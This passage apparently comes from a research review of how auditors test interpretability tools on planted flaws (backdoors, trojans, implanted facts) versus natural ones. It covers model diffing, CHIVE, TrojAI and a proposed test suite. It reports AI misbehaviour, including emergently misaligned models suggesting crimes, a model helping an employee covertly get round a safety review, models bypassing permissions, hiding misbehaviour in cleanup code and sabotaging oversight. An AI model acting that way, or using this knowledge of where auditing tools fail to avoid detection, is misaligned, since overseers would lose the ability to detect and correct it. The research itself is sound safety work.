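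Distillation doesn't always hide a flaw, either. Activation oracles did well on the students of instructed teachers, but those teachers and some of their students also tended to show the behaviour in irrelevant contexts, which would have made it easier to find.

### Why mixing in other data has inconsistent effects

Minder and colleagues planted a false fact by training on 40,000 documents about it, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary web text, up to 80,000 samples. Adding 4,000 samples greatly reduced the trace, and with 40,000 samples no agent averaged a grade above 2. They recommend that builders of model organisms mix in as much unrelated data as they can while still getting the model to learn the behaviour.

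Szablewski and colleagues also mixed in an equal amount of other data, but the effect was inconsistent. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, activation oracles became substantially less accurate in two, became substantially more accurate in two, and stayed about the same in four.

The results may conflict partly because the teams held different things constant. In the earlier experiment, mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, most of all in the Llama, where the trace disappeared fastest. Some of the trace may therefore have disappeared because the flaw itself was weaker. Szablewski and colleagues matched expression rates, which sometimes meant training the mixed model for much longer. They trained their OLMo cake model with mixed DPO data on about 13,500 examples, half of them about cakes, while the unmixed one needed only about 2,700. The mixed model was therefore trained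 on roughly two and a half times as many cake examples, which could have restored some of the trace that mixing removed.

The experiments also differ in other ways. Szablewski and colleagues used at most 1,440 examples for any document-trained model, so there may have been a much smaller trace to dilute. They later found that about 36% of the conversations they mixed in were duplicates. Mixing in other data often helps, so it is reasonable to keep doing it, but a benchmark builder can't assume that it makes a target realistic or even harder to find.

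### What a reference model contributes

Nearly all the strong results above come from model diffing. Without a second model to compare against, a tool has to distinguish the flaw from everything else the model represents, such as grammar, the subject of the text and its likely next words.

The submarine model's 69% score depended on the subtraction, which gave the tool something to compare the model with. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the same model's final-layer activations without subtracting anything, related words received about 0.001% of the probability.

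When a flaw comes from ordinary training, even the developer may have no checkpoint that differs from the final model mainly in that flaw, and outside auditors may have only the final model. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference for comparison, and worry that tools that do well on planted flaws will be of limited use on those models.

Switching between closely related reference models can change a tool's results. The main experiments used the checkpoint from before preference training as the reference, and others used a model that had gone through preference training without the planted behaviour. The two references often gave similar results for oracles and steering, but widely different scores for the logit lens. An auditor with several plausible references could therefore reach different conclusions from the same tool, depending on which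 one they used.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also describes a black-box method that may get round the problem. It compares two models' next-word predictions and exaggerates the differences. It performed as well as the weight-based method, and it also worked when the researchers replaced the original model with a reference that had a safety prompt. This is encouraging, but the test used *AuditBench*, so the behaviours were still planted.

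Some tools have trouble finding planted flaws even when the original model is available for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare 12 Gemma models with the original on generic prompts, and only one model produced a signal above the noise. With prompts on military subjects, all five submarine models did. An auditor who already suspected a problem with military subjects could have used the autoencoder to investigate it, but probably wouldn't have got the idea from the autoencoder.

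### How far the assumption holds

The assumption that planted flaws are easier targets is best supported for tools that compare activations, on models trained on many documents about one subject. The trace left by that training would make a planted flaw easier for such a tool to find than a natural one. If the trace raised a capable tool's chance of finding the flaw to 99% and an incapable tool's to 90%, a success would raise the auditor's confidence that the tool is capable from 30% to only 32%, while a miss would lower it to 4%. The original argument about failure and success would then be almost entirely right.

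The evidence that planted flaws are easier to find is weaker for demonstration-trained models, and it mostly disappears for integrated and distilled models. Nobody has shown that a flaw activation oracles find 6% or 11% of the time is easier to find than a natural one, and it could well be harder to find than some natural flaws.

There is also little evidence that planted flaws are easier to find with tools that work without a reference model. On the Italian-food models, activation oracles that read a single model's activations did about equally well whichever way the researchers had planted the behaviour. Large differences between planting methods appeared only when the oracles compared two models. The more artificial methods therefore didn't seem to make this flaw easier to find from one model alone. The logit-lens readings that Cloud and Slocum describe may be a counterexample, but they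 come from an informal analysis of models with very salient facts.

Another problem with the assumption is that how easy a flaw is to find can depend on the tool. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of models by difficulty changed with the tool. A flaw that most tools find can therefore be hard for a tool that relies on something different, perhaps even one that would be good at finding natural flaws. Before giving a miss much weight, an auditor would want evidence that the flaw is easy for tools of the same kind.

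These experiments are also hard to extend to hidden objectives in frontier models. Szablewski and colleagues' models have only about a billion parameters, and their quirks are much simpler than a goal that a model pursues and conceals. Integrated training altered only one stage of training. The researchers expect flaws from earlier stages to be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this. Every flaw was planted, so the experiments compare only more and less artificial planting. It is reasonable to guess that natural flaws are harder still to find, though Cloud and Slocum raise the possibility that a scheming model's tendencies would be salient even when it isn't scheming. A hidden objective that influenced everything the model did might be quite easy to detect.

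A direct test would compare natural and planted versions of the same flaw. Researchers could take a model with public training data and find an unwanted behaviour they can trace to part of that data. They would retrain the model without that part and check that the behaviour had gone. They would then plant the behaviour in the retrained model by several methods, making sure each planted version showed it as often as the original model did. Finally, they would try a wide range of tools on all the versions, with the same investigator and equally good reference models.

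Researchers could test the assumption that planted flaws are easier to find by measuring what proportion of the tools that found the natural flaw also found the planted one. They could also measure this proportion among the tools that missed the natural flaw. The higher it is, the weaker the evidence that finding a planted flaw provides about a tool's ability to find natural ones. To establish with 95% confidence that tools capable of finding the natural flaw miss the planted version less than 5% of the time, researchers would need 59 successes without a miss, from reasonably independent combinations of tools and flaws. This would require finding and tracing many natural flaws, but for flaws that come from preference data, retraining small models takes little compute. Each of Szablewski and colleagues' integrated runs took about four hours on four GPUs.

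## Do tools that find planted flaws help with behaviour nobody planted?

A tool that finds planted flaws could be useful for natural ones even if planted flaws are easier to find. People who count a tool's varied record of success in its favour expect some of that success to carry over to natural flaws. The evidence comes from side effects of deliberate training, odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, image classifiers that nobody tampered with, and a few real debugging cases. Interpretability tools explained the side effects well, though their users already knew a lot. The tools made no measurable difference on the ordinary conversations.

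### Side effects of narrow training

Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data leads to misbehaviour on unrelated subjects, is a semi-natural flaw that researchers can produce at will. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced it in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of the model on correct or incorrect answers. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money, although the researchers had not planted this behaviour.

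To find out what had changed inside the models, the team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might bring out the misbehaviour, and ranked the features by how much their activity increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, and kept the ten that produced the most misbehaviour with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Steering misaligned models away from these features suppressed the misbehaviour. The most effective feature, which they called "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined.

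This is a success on behaviour that nobody planted. The team trained the autoencoder only on text from GPT-4o's pretraining, so the bad advice did not shape its dictionary. But the investigators started with most of what an auditor would have to discover. They had the original model, the fine-tuning data, prompts that elicited the misbehaviour and a grader that detected it, which they also used to select the features. The autoencoder helped them explain behaviour they already knew about, but an auditor would first have to find that behaviour.

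The team came closest to discovery when it used the toxic persona feature as an early warning. With it, the team could tell misaligned models from aligned ones, and could sometimes predict that a training procedure would cause misalignment before seeing any in the answers it sampled. A developer who monitored the feature might therefore catch the same problem in a new model, but would have less reason to expect it to reveal a different kind of flaw.

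Activation oracles and the agent that read activation differences have also done well on emergently misaligned models, but their task was to identify the extra training, which researchers had chosen, rather than the misalignment that arose as a side effect.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in four models with publicly available weights. Training on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas people use to get round a model's safety training. It weakened those related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering individual features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found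 recurring stories about villains and domination.

So sparse autoencoders have a good record of explaining this flaw, and not only in GPT-4o. It is less clear how well the flaw represents natural ones. It comes from narrow fine-tuning, which can leave an unusually readable trace, and it seems harder to produce with realistic data. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Learning to cheat on real coding tasks made models more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

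### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviour that no researcher had caused, even indirectly. The team includes developers of activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, so it had little reason to want the tools to fail.

Natural behaviour doesn't come with a known cause, but researchers can change the prompt and see whether the behaviour goes away. The team's pipeline, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), automates this in four steps:

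1. **Sample.** The target model answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. For each behaviour, it writes a yes-or-no question that can be answered from one response.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 different ways and collects 30 new responses to each version. Another model answers the yes-or-no question for every response, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after each edit.
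4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep investigations that average at least 8 out of 10.

For example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing this function:

$$\text{randomNum}(\text{max},\text{min})=\lfloor \text{random}\times \text{max}\rfloor+\text{min},$$

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With the arguments 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, claiming that the numbers went from 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters really did lowered the rate only from 87% to 73%. The agent concluded that Gemma was relying on the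 names instead of the arithmetic.

Explanations like this one are often convincing, but Karvonen and colleagues expected many to be partly wrong, so they scored the tools only against the measured effects of the edits. From each investigation they drew up to four claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded those in between. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, the standard error of the difference is at most about 13 points, so chance alone would very rarely produce a change of 50.

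The false claims were not obviously false, because the agent had selected each edit as worth trying. The researchers removed claims about vague causes, edits whose effects they couldn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

### No uplift from three tools

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also use up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three kinds of tool had helped investigators in earlier auditing games. The predictor could read the target's activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

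The table gives the scores on Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
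| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini much worse. The tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Restoring the claims the researchers had filtered out of the Gemma set made no difference.

Careless use of the tools is unlikely to explain this. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and the amount of output per call, revised the instructions by hand, and had another Claude model spend a night optimising prompts and settings for each tool, but none of these changes produced uplift. The predictor also didn't ignore the tools. Their output changed its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, depending on the tool, but the corrections and new mistakes roughly cancelled out.

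One improvement involved a user who pasted in code recovered from a compiled program. Gemma misread one expression as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising the code. Opus first thought the surrounding code had caused this mistake. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned preventing optimisation at every word of Gemma's explanation, and never mentioned the surrounding code. Opus correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association between the expression and the trick, and would make the same mistake if it saw the expression alone.

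In another case, the same tool misled Opus. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. But xqc is a famous streamer, and according to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model was thinking of examples of famous streamers. Opus lowered its probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

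### Why reading activations did not help

Karvonen and colleagues think natural behaviours differ from auditing games in where the cause is. A planted flaw can show up in the activations as something that doesn't come from the conversation. When a model is hiding a secret word, for instance, an investigator can look for a concept that is active at the start of the model's reply but appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually a feature of the prompt, such as a pair of parameter names. An investigator who sees the model representing those names learns nothing new, because they are already in the conversation.

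The missing information is the link between the feature and the behaviour. The tools' output almost always mentioned both, but a judge model that examined 479 claims in which the edit really did change the behaviour found an explicit causal link in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 3 of them (0.6%). The figure rose only to 1.2% when the judge examined the descriptions of every word in the conversations, so the problem wasn't simply that Opus had looked in the wrong places.

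Vaguer hints were common but added little. The judge found at least one description supporting the claimed link for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. On this set of claims, scoring each claim by how often such hints appeared gave 0.60, compared with 0.77 for Opus reading only the conversation. Combining the two improved the score by 0.001. When the tool's output did change an answer, it usually made Opus less likely to answer that the edit mattered. This lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

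These figures show that the autoencoder's output lacked the information, but not whether the activations contained it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that recovering causes might require examining the model's weights or tracing its computation. Alternatively, the activations may contain causal information that current tools miss but better tools could extract.

### What changed besides the origin of the behaviour

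CHIVE doesn't establish that the tools work on planted behaviour but not on natural behaviour, because it also changed the task. In most auditing games, the investigator has to identify an unknown behaviour, whereas in CHIVE the predictor knows the behaviour and has to say whether a given edit would change it. To separate the two effects, researchers would need results from both tasks on both planted and natural behaviour.

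| Origin | Identify an unknown behaviour | Predict how a known behaviour responds to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | Tools often help | Most tools didn't help in *Pando* |
| Natural | Little direct evidence | Tools didn't help in CHIVE |

The *Pando* result suggests that whether tools help may depend more on the task than on whether the behaviour was planted. Its decision rules were planted, yet most of the tools didn't help there either, and the suggested explanation was much the same: the tools showed what a model represented but not what it used. This comparison is only suggestive, because *Pando* differs from CHIVE in other ways and planting the rules had damaged some of its models. A cleaner test would ask CHIVE's questions about planted behaviour, using the same tools and predictor.

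CHIVE also removed some advantages that tools have in tests on planted flaws. The tools had no earlier version of the model to compare with, whereas many of the best results on planted flaws relied on one. The conversation already contained the behaviour and its probable causes, so the predictor had a lot to go on even without the tools. There may also have been little room for improvement. The highest achievable score is unknown, because some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them.

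*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes tests closer to auditing, in which a monitor had to judge whether Qwen3.6-27B had lied, cheated or deferred to a user's opinion. Some of the lies were fairly natural, such as claiming to have run code that the model had never run. Averaged over five sets of tests, an activation oracle scored 0.796 and a more capable model that only read the conversations scored 0.828. These tests don't measure uplift, because no monitor had both the conversation and the oracle. But the results give no reason to think that the oracle would do much better at detecting misbehaviour than it did in CHIVE.

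The same experiments do suggest that a model's internals contain useful information. The researchers trained Qwen to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, and this "observer" scored 0.907. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers attribute the gap to the observer sharing Qwen's weights. However, both larger models did worse than the monitor that had received no such training, so the training may have suited them badly. In a similar comparison using CHIVE's claims, Karvonen and colleagues found that models trained to predict how edits would change their own behaviour did no better than other models trained on the same data.

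### Whether failure on checkable cases is a bad sign

CHIVE's questions have no practical use in themselves, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit. Karvonen and colleagues defend them as a proxy for cases where nothing else can check the answer. People most need interpretability tools in those cases, but nobody can measure a tool's accuracy there. The best available substitute is to ask the same kind of question, why an unusual behaviour happened, where researchers can check the answer. They argue that if a tool can't help with simple, checkable causes, that is a bad sign for cases where the cause is harder to find.

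This is the easier-target assumption again, applied to simple natural behaviour instead of planted flaws. Such behaviour may not be easier for these tools either. In a post accompanying the paper, the researchers note that most of CHIVE's behaviours are things like coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader is doing something more sophisticated, which it may represent more clearly. A tool could then miss the reason for a mistake about a random-number function but detect an intention to deceive.

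How much a lack of uplift in CHIVE should worry an auditor depends on how likely a capable tool would be to show none. Suppose the auditor starts out 30% confident that a tool can find natural hidden objectives, and that an incapable tool would have a 95% chance of showing no uplift. If a capable tool would have a 60% chance of showing no uplift, the result should lower the auditor's confidence to 21%. If a capable tool would have only a 30% chance, the auditor's confidence should fall to 12%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but CHIVE's behaviours are so unlike hidden objectives that the smaller drop seems more reasonable.

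The researchers still value the tools because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can. Many practical uses differ from CHIVE's task. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model suspected it was being tested. Evidence of that suspicion is useful even if the auditor can't tell what effect it had. Auditors also tend to follow up unusually specific or surprising output, which may be more informative than the average output in CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues say their results neither validate nor invalidate these uses.

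### Natural weaknesses in image classifiers

Research on trojans offers a different way to compare planted and natural flaws. In TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, teams built trojan detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and trojaned models. Some clean models repeatedly set off the detectors, and the evaluators wondered whether these models had acquired weaknesses that behaved like trojans.

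*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes several attempts to find out. The evaluators first took each team's best detector and picked out the clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly flagged as trojaned. Over the first 12 rounds, there were 126 such models out of 1,730 clean ones, or about 7%. They made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models in nine of the rounds, and the other three rounds had only one or two each.

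In several rounds, the misclassified models had received more adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately altered inputs to make it more robust. In one round, half of the misclassified models had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets, a set of grocery reviews. But many models with the same characteristics were classified correctly, and the evaluators did not establish that the misclassified ones contained real weaknesses. The detectors may have been less accurate on models trained in certain ways.

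The evaluators then looked directly for natural weaknesses in models that classify traffic signs. For both clean and trojaned models, they tried to construct small patches that, like a trojan's trigger, would make the model misclassify any sign they appeared on. They started from five different random patterns each time.

Some of the patches for trojaned models worked on more than 80% of images. The evaluators found that many of these were rediscoveries of the planted trojan. Among those attacking a category of sign that had a trigger, 73% produced the same wrong answer as the trigger. Once the evaluators set aside patches that overlapped with a planted trojan, clean and trojaned models looked equally vulnerable. The planted triggers worked almost every time, but none of the remaining patches that resembled them worked more than 80% of the time.

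This supports the idea that planted flaws are easier to find, at least when the method is to search for a reliable trigger. A search is more likely to find a patch that always works than one that works only sometimes. The natural weaknesses were real but less reliable, and the evaluators concluded that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack". The report's summary leaves out this difference when it says that natural trojans can potentially be exploited just like planted ones.

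The evaluators also concluded that natural weaknesses did not seem to be distorting the programme's results. The evidence is limited, because they ran the patch experiment on models from round 11, in which the detectors had repeatedly misclassified only one of 108 clean models. The experiment therefore couldn't explain the false alarms in the rounds where they were common.

A third study looked for natural weaknesses that have nothing to do with patches. The evaluators trained a network to sort satellite images into about 60 types of facility, then checked whether its error rate depended on things that shouldn't matter, such as cloud cover, location or time of day. For each type of facility, they compared the error rate $p$ on $n$ images taken under one condition with the error rate $p'$ on $n'$ images taken under another:

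$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}},$$

where $p^*$ is the error rate on both sets together. A score beyond about 2 in either direction is usually considered statistically significant. For military facilities, comparing images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all the others gave a score of −14.3.

The evaluators tried 288 time windows for each type of facility and reported the most extreme, but that alone wouldn't produce a score this large. The difference is probably real, but the time of day may not have caused it, since images taken at that hour might show different places or different kinds of base. The calculation also assumes that the conditions are independent, which the evaluators acknowledge is a strong assumption. They did not test whether models with high scores trigger more false alarms, leaving that to future work.

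The final report's chapter on natural trojans in language models includes experiments only on planted ones. In one, the evaluators gave a trojaned Llama 2 model a single request for help with robbing a bank, with and without the trigger, and measured its attention to each word. In another, they compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two trojaned versions on two sets of five prompts. The trojaned models attended more to their own triggers. This may help to explain how planted trojans work, but it provides no evidence about natural ones.

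Planting a flaw doesn't guarantee that a tool can find it, either. The evaluators trained sparse autoencoders on a clean question-answering model and on one with a known trojan, triggered by the word "playfully". They could not establish that any feature represented the trojan, because an ordinary control word changed the active features in similar ways. But the OpenAI team found features that controlled emergent misalignment, which nobody had planted. Together, these results show that knowing a flaw's origin isn't enough to predict whether a tool will find it, though the models and autoencoders were too different to show that semi-natural flaws are generally easier to find.

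### Debugging real models

The most direct evidence that a tool helps with natural flaws would be cases where developers used it to fix one. One of the few public cases is Claude Opus 4.6 replying in Russian to English prompts. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne" in the prompt, so the mention of vodka wasn't needed to trigger the behaviour. They then found the faulty training data.

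It is less clear that they needed the tool. Karvonen and colleagues took this case and three others from the same work and tested whether a language model could guess the cause without any interpretability tool. In one of the others, the model planned the rhyme in a couplet in advance. In another, a calculator gave the model a wrong result, and the model reported the right answer without mentioning the discrepancy because it had already worked out the answer itself. In the last, the model kept stating a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicted, because it had memorised that answer in training.

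The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for five hypotheses. They chose models whose training data predated the natural-language autoencoder paper. The table shows how often a model's first guess, or one of its first three, was the cause the tool had revealed.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first | Opus 4.5: first three |
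|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in another language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Misreporting the calculator's result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Both models usually guessed the cause within three attempts, which counts against the common view that the tools are valuable mainly for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could suggest a roughly correct cause for almost any unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the harder problem is working out which guess is right, and CHIVE tested that.

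The test has some weaknesses. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have included the most relevant details without meaning to. An earlier paper had already reported that a Claude model plans its rhymes, so the models may have learned about that case in training. The test also covered only four cases, which may not be typical of the problems developers use the tools for.

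A tool can also be useful when investigators could have guessed the cause without it. Singling out the right hypothesis from ten plausible ones can save a lot of work, particularly when checking each one means searching through training data. These cases show that the tool can contribute to a successful investigation, but not how much, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't compare how long the cases took to solve with and without it.

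In all four cases, somebody had already noticed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools may be more useful for scanning many conversations for signs of something unusual, or for finding out what a fine-tuned model has learned. Both tasks are closer to what an auditor looking for a hidden objective would do, and the guessing test doesn't measure either.

### Claims in system cards

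Developers publish system cards describing a new model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 include findings from interpretability tools on questions whose answers nobody can check directly, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these findings come with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

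Researchers can test such readings indirectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as suspecting a test more often during tests than during conversations with real users. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic made such descriptions less common. This is reasonable evidence that the tool detects something related to suspicion, but it doesn't show that any particular description is correct, or that the suspicion affected what the model did.

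Recent system cards also include claims about what a model believed. Karvonen and colleagues give two examples: that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions, and that a model knew its cleanup code was hiding something it had done wrong. Neither claim mentions causes, but the first is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed its permissions had it thought that doing so was wrong. CHIVE tests this kind of claim, about what would happen if something were different, and the tools gave no uplift on it.

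A further problem with the second example is that researchers often take these readings after the model has acted. A model that has just written code that hides its misbehaviour may represent that the code hides something, much as a person reading the code would, even if the model did not intend to hide anything when it started.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and checking them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. These checks can be difficult. For example, to test whether a model bypassed its permissions because it considered the bypass legitimate, researchers would have to change that view without changing anything else that might affect its decision.

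A simpler improvement would be to have someone draw conclusions from the conversation alone, then see what the tool adds. Most case studies in system cards don't include this comparison, so it is usually impossible to tell whether the tool revealed anything a careful reader of the conversation would have missed.

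## Combining planted, semi-natural and natural targets in one test suite

Auditors cannot judge how far to trust a tool from one kind of target alone. Planted flaws have known answers but may be unlike real flaws, and researchers know only part of the answer for natural behaviours, which are realistic. A suite with several kinds of target can be informative if researchers decide in advance which claim each kind is meant to support. The suite in this table is a proposal, though many of its parts come from published work.

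| Target | Claim it can support | Source of the right answer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy planted flaws | A tool that misses them isn't ready for audits | The training that planted them | Whether natural flaws are harder for this tool |
| Hard planted flaws | A tool's success doesn't depend on one way of planting | The training, plus measured behaviour | Whether any method resembles the way real flaws arise |
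| Semi-natural flaws | A tool helps people discover behaviour nobody specified | Behavioural tests after training | Side effects that the tests missed |
| Natural behaviours | A tool helps with ordinary models | Prompt edits, known facts or traced training data | Causes and knowledge that no experiment reaches |
| Clean models | How often a tool raises false alarms | The absence of any planted flaw | Natural flaws that were already there |

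### Planted flaws

Easy planted flaws work as a screen. A flaw is easy if several unrelated tools have already found it, including at least one that works like the tool under test. Researchers would first check the flaw, the model and the investigator, as described earlier, so that a miss is informative. They need only a handful of easy flaws, since they would learn little from more of the same kind. Passing means only that the tool is worth testing further.

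Hard planted flaws test whether a tool still succeeds when the planting method changes. Researchers would plant each behaviour using demonstrations, documents and preference training, with and without concealment training. They would also include integrated and distilled models, which were hard to read with activation oracles. They should report a separate score for each method.

Researchers disagree about whether to mix other data into the training data used for planting. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, to make the trace of planting harder to read. Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in chat data, because they found that models trained on mixed demonstrations lost chat quality and reasoned less naturally. The suite could include models trained with and without the mixed-in data. If a tool did worse on the mixed versions, health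 checks would help show whether the cause was a fainter trace or a damaged model.

### Semi-natural flaws

A planted flaw starts as a researcher's description, so it is always something somebody has already thought of. To avoid this limit, one team could train models on narrow, flawed data, such as the incorrect advice that causes emergent misalignment, without deciding what the side effects should be. It would train control models on correct answers to the same questions, run a wide range of behavioural tests on both sets of models, and list every difference it could reproduce. A second team would then receive a flawed model, without the data or the list, and try to find what was wrong with it.

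The list of side effects will be incomplete. If an investigator reports something that isn't on it, the report could be a false alarm or a real discovery, so researchers should test the claim on new prompts before marking it wrong. They can then measure how many of the investigator's claims are true and how many of the listed side effects the investigator found, but not what share of all the side effects the investigator found.

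The suite would need side effects other than emergent misalignment. Otherwise a tool that only looked for something like GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature would score well without being able to discover anything else. Rewarding a model for passing badly written programming tests, or for pleasing users, might produce different side effects. Some of these training runs will produce models with no unexpected behavior, and the suite should keep those too, so that an investigator can't succeed by always reporting broad misalignment.

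### Natural behaviours and censorship

CHIVE can supply natural behaviours whose causes researchers have tested by editing the prompt. Each investigation costs $1 to $2, according to Karvonen and colleagues, which is cheap enough to replace a suite's targets regularly. CHIVE can also look for behaviour that auditors care about. In one case, a model helped an employee covertly get round a safety review, and the investigating agent traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". But these targets test only whether a tool helps someone predict the effect of changing the prompt, not whether it can reveal something the model is withholding.

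Censorship in released language models offers a way to test that. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies two Qwen3 models that their Chinese developer trained to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often state falsehoods or refuse to answer, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have some of the censored knowledge.

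The developer intended this flaw, so it isn't strictly natural. But the developer built it into a product for its own reasons, which makes it less likely to have the artefacts of a researcher's brief fine-tuning.

The researchers generated 960 questions about 12 subjects and kept 100 that the larger Qwen model answered especially inaccurately. They tuned their techniques on ten of these and tested them on the other 90. To find out what a good answer would contain, they had an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer each question 20 times. They kept more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three answers and that another model confirmed. They could then count how many of these facts a technique got the censored models to state.

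Several simple techniques worked well, including having the model continue raw text, filling its context with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions, and fine-tuning it on general honesty data. Across ten responses per question, the smaller Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts before honesty fine-tuning and 73% after. The fine-tuning data was unrelated to the censored subjects, so it couldn't have taught the model these facts.

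White-box tools haven't clearly done better than these techniques so far. Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that a sparse autoencoder was effective at revealing the facts, since most of its features only reflected the words in the text. They had kept keywords about Chinese subjects out of the feature labels so that the autoencoder couldn't be used to search its own training data, as it may have been in Anthropic's auditing game.

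They also tried to detect false answers with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. The probes worked fairly well, but the censored model was also good at judging its own answers when the researchers presented them as another model's. The probes were about as accurate as the model's own judgments on the smaller model and less accurate on the larger one.

The facts on the list are true, but the model may not have learned all of them. If a technique gets the model to state a fact, the model had probably learned it, but if every technique fails, the model may be withholding the fact or may never have learned it. The investigator also knows which subjects to ask about. Concealing the subjects wouldn't help much, because an agent that recognised a Qwen model could guess political censorship immediately. So censorship is a good test of whether a tool can extract withheld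 knowledge, but a poor test of whether it can reveal a flaw that nobody suspects.

### Clean models

Clean models shouldn't all be untouched originals, because a tool could then score perfectly by detecting whether a model had received any extra training. Some should be trained just as narrowly on something harmless, such as accurate gardening advice. Others should be given extra adversarial training. In several TrojAI rounds, such training was more common among the clean models that set off detectors.

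The censorship questions need a similar check, because a prompt that asks a model to speak as an "unbiased" AI might lead it to invent a scandal. Researchers should try the same prompts on uncensored models and with uncontroversial subjects, and count the false claims.

A clean model may also have flaws of its own. Sheshadri and colleagues left the original model's quirks in *AuditBench* and point out that agents may report these instead of the planted behaviour. If new prompts confirm that a clean model behaves as an investigator claims, the report isn't a false alarm. New prompts can't test a claim about a hidden goal that has no visible effect, so nobody can show that the claim is false.

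The suite would also need many clean models. A tool that raised no false alarms on 20 of them could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 14%, by the formula used earlier for repeated runs.

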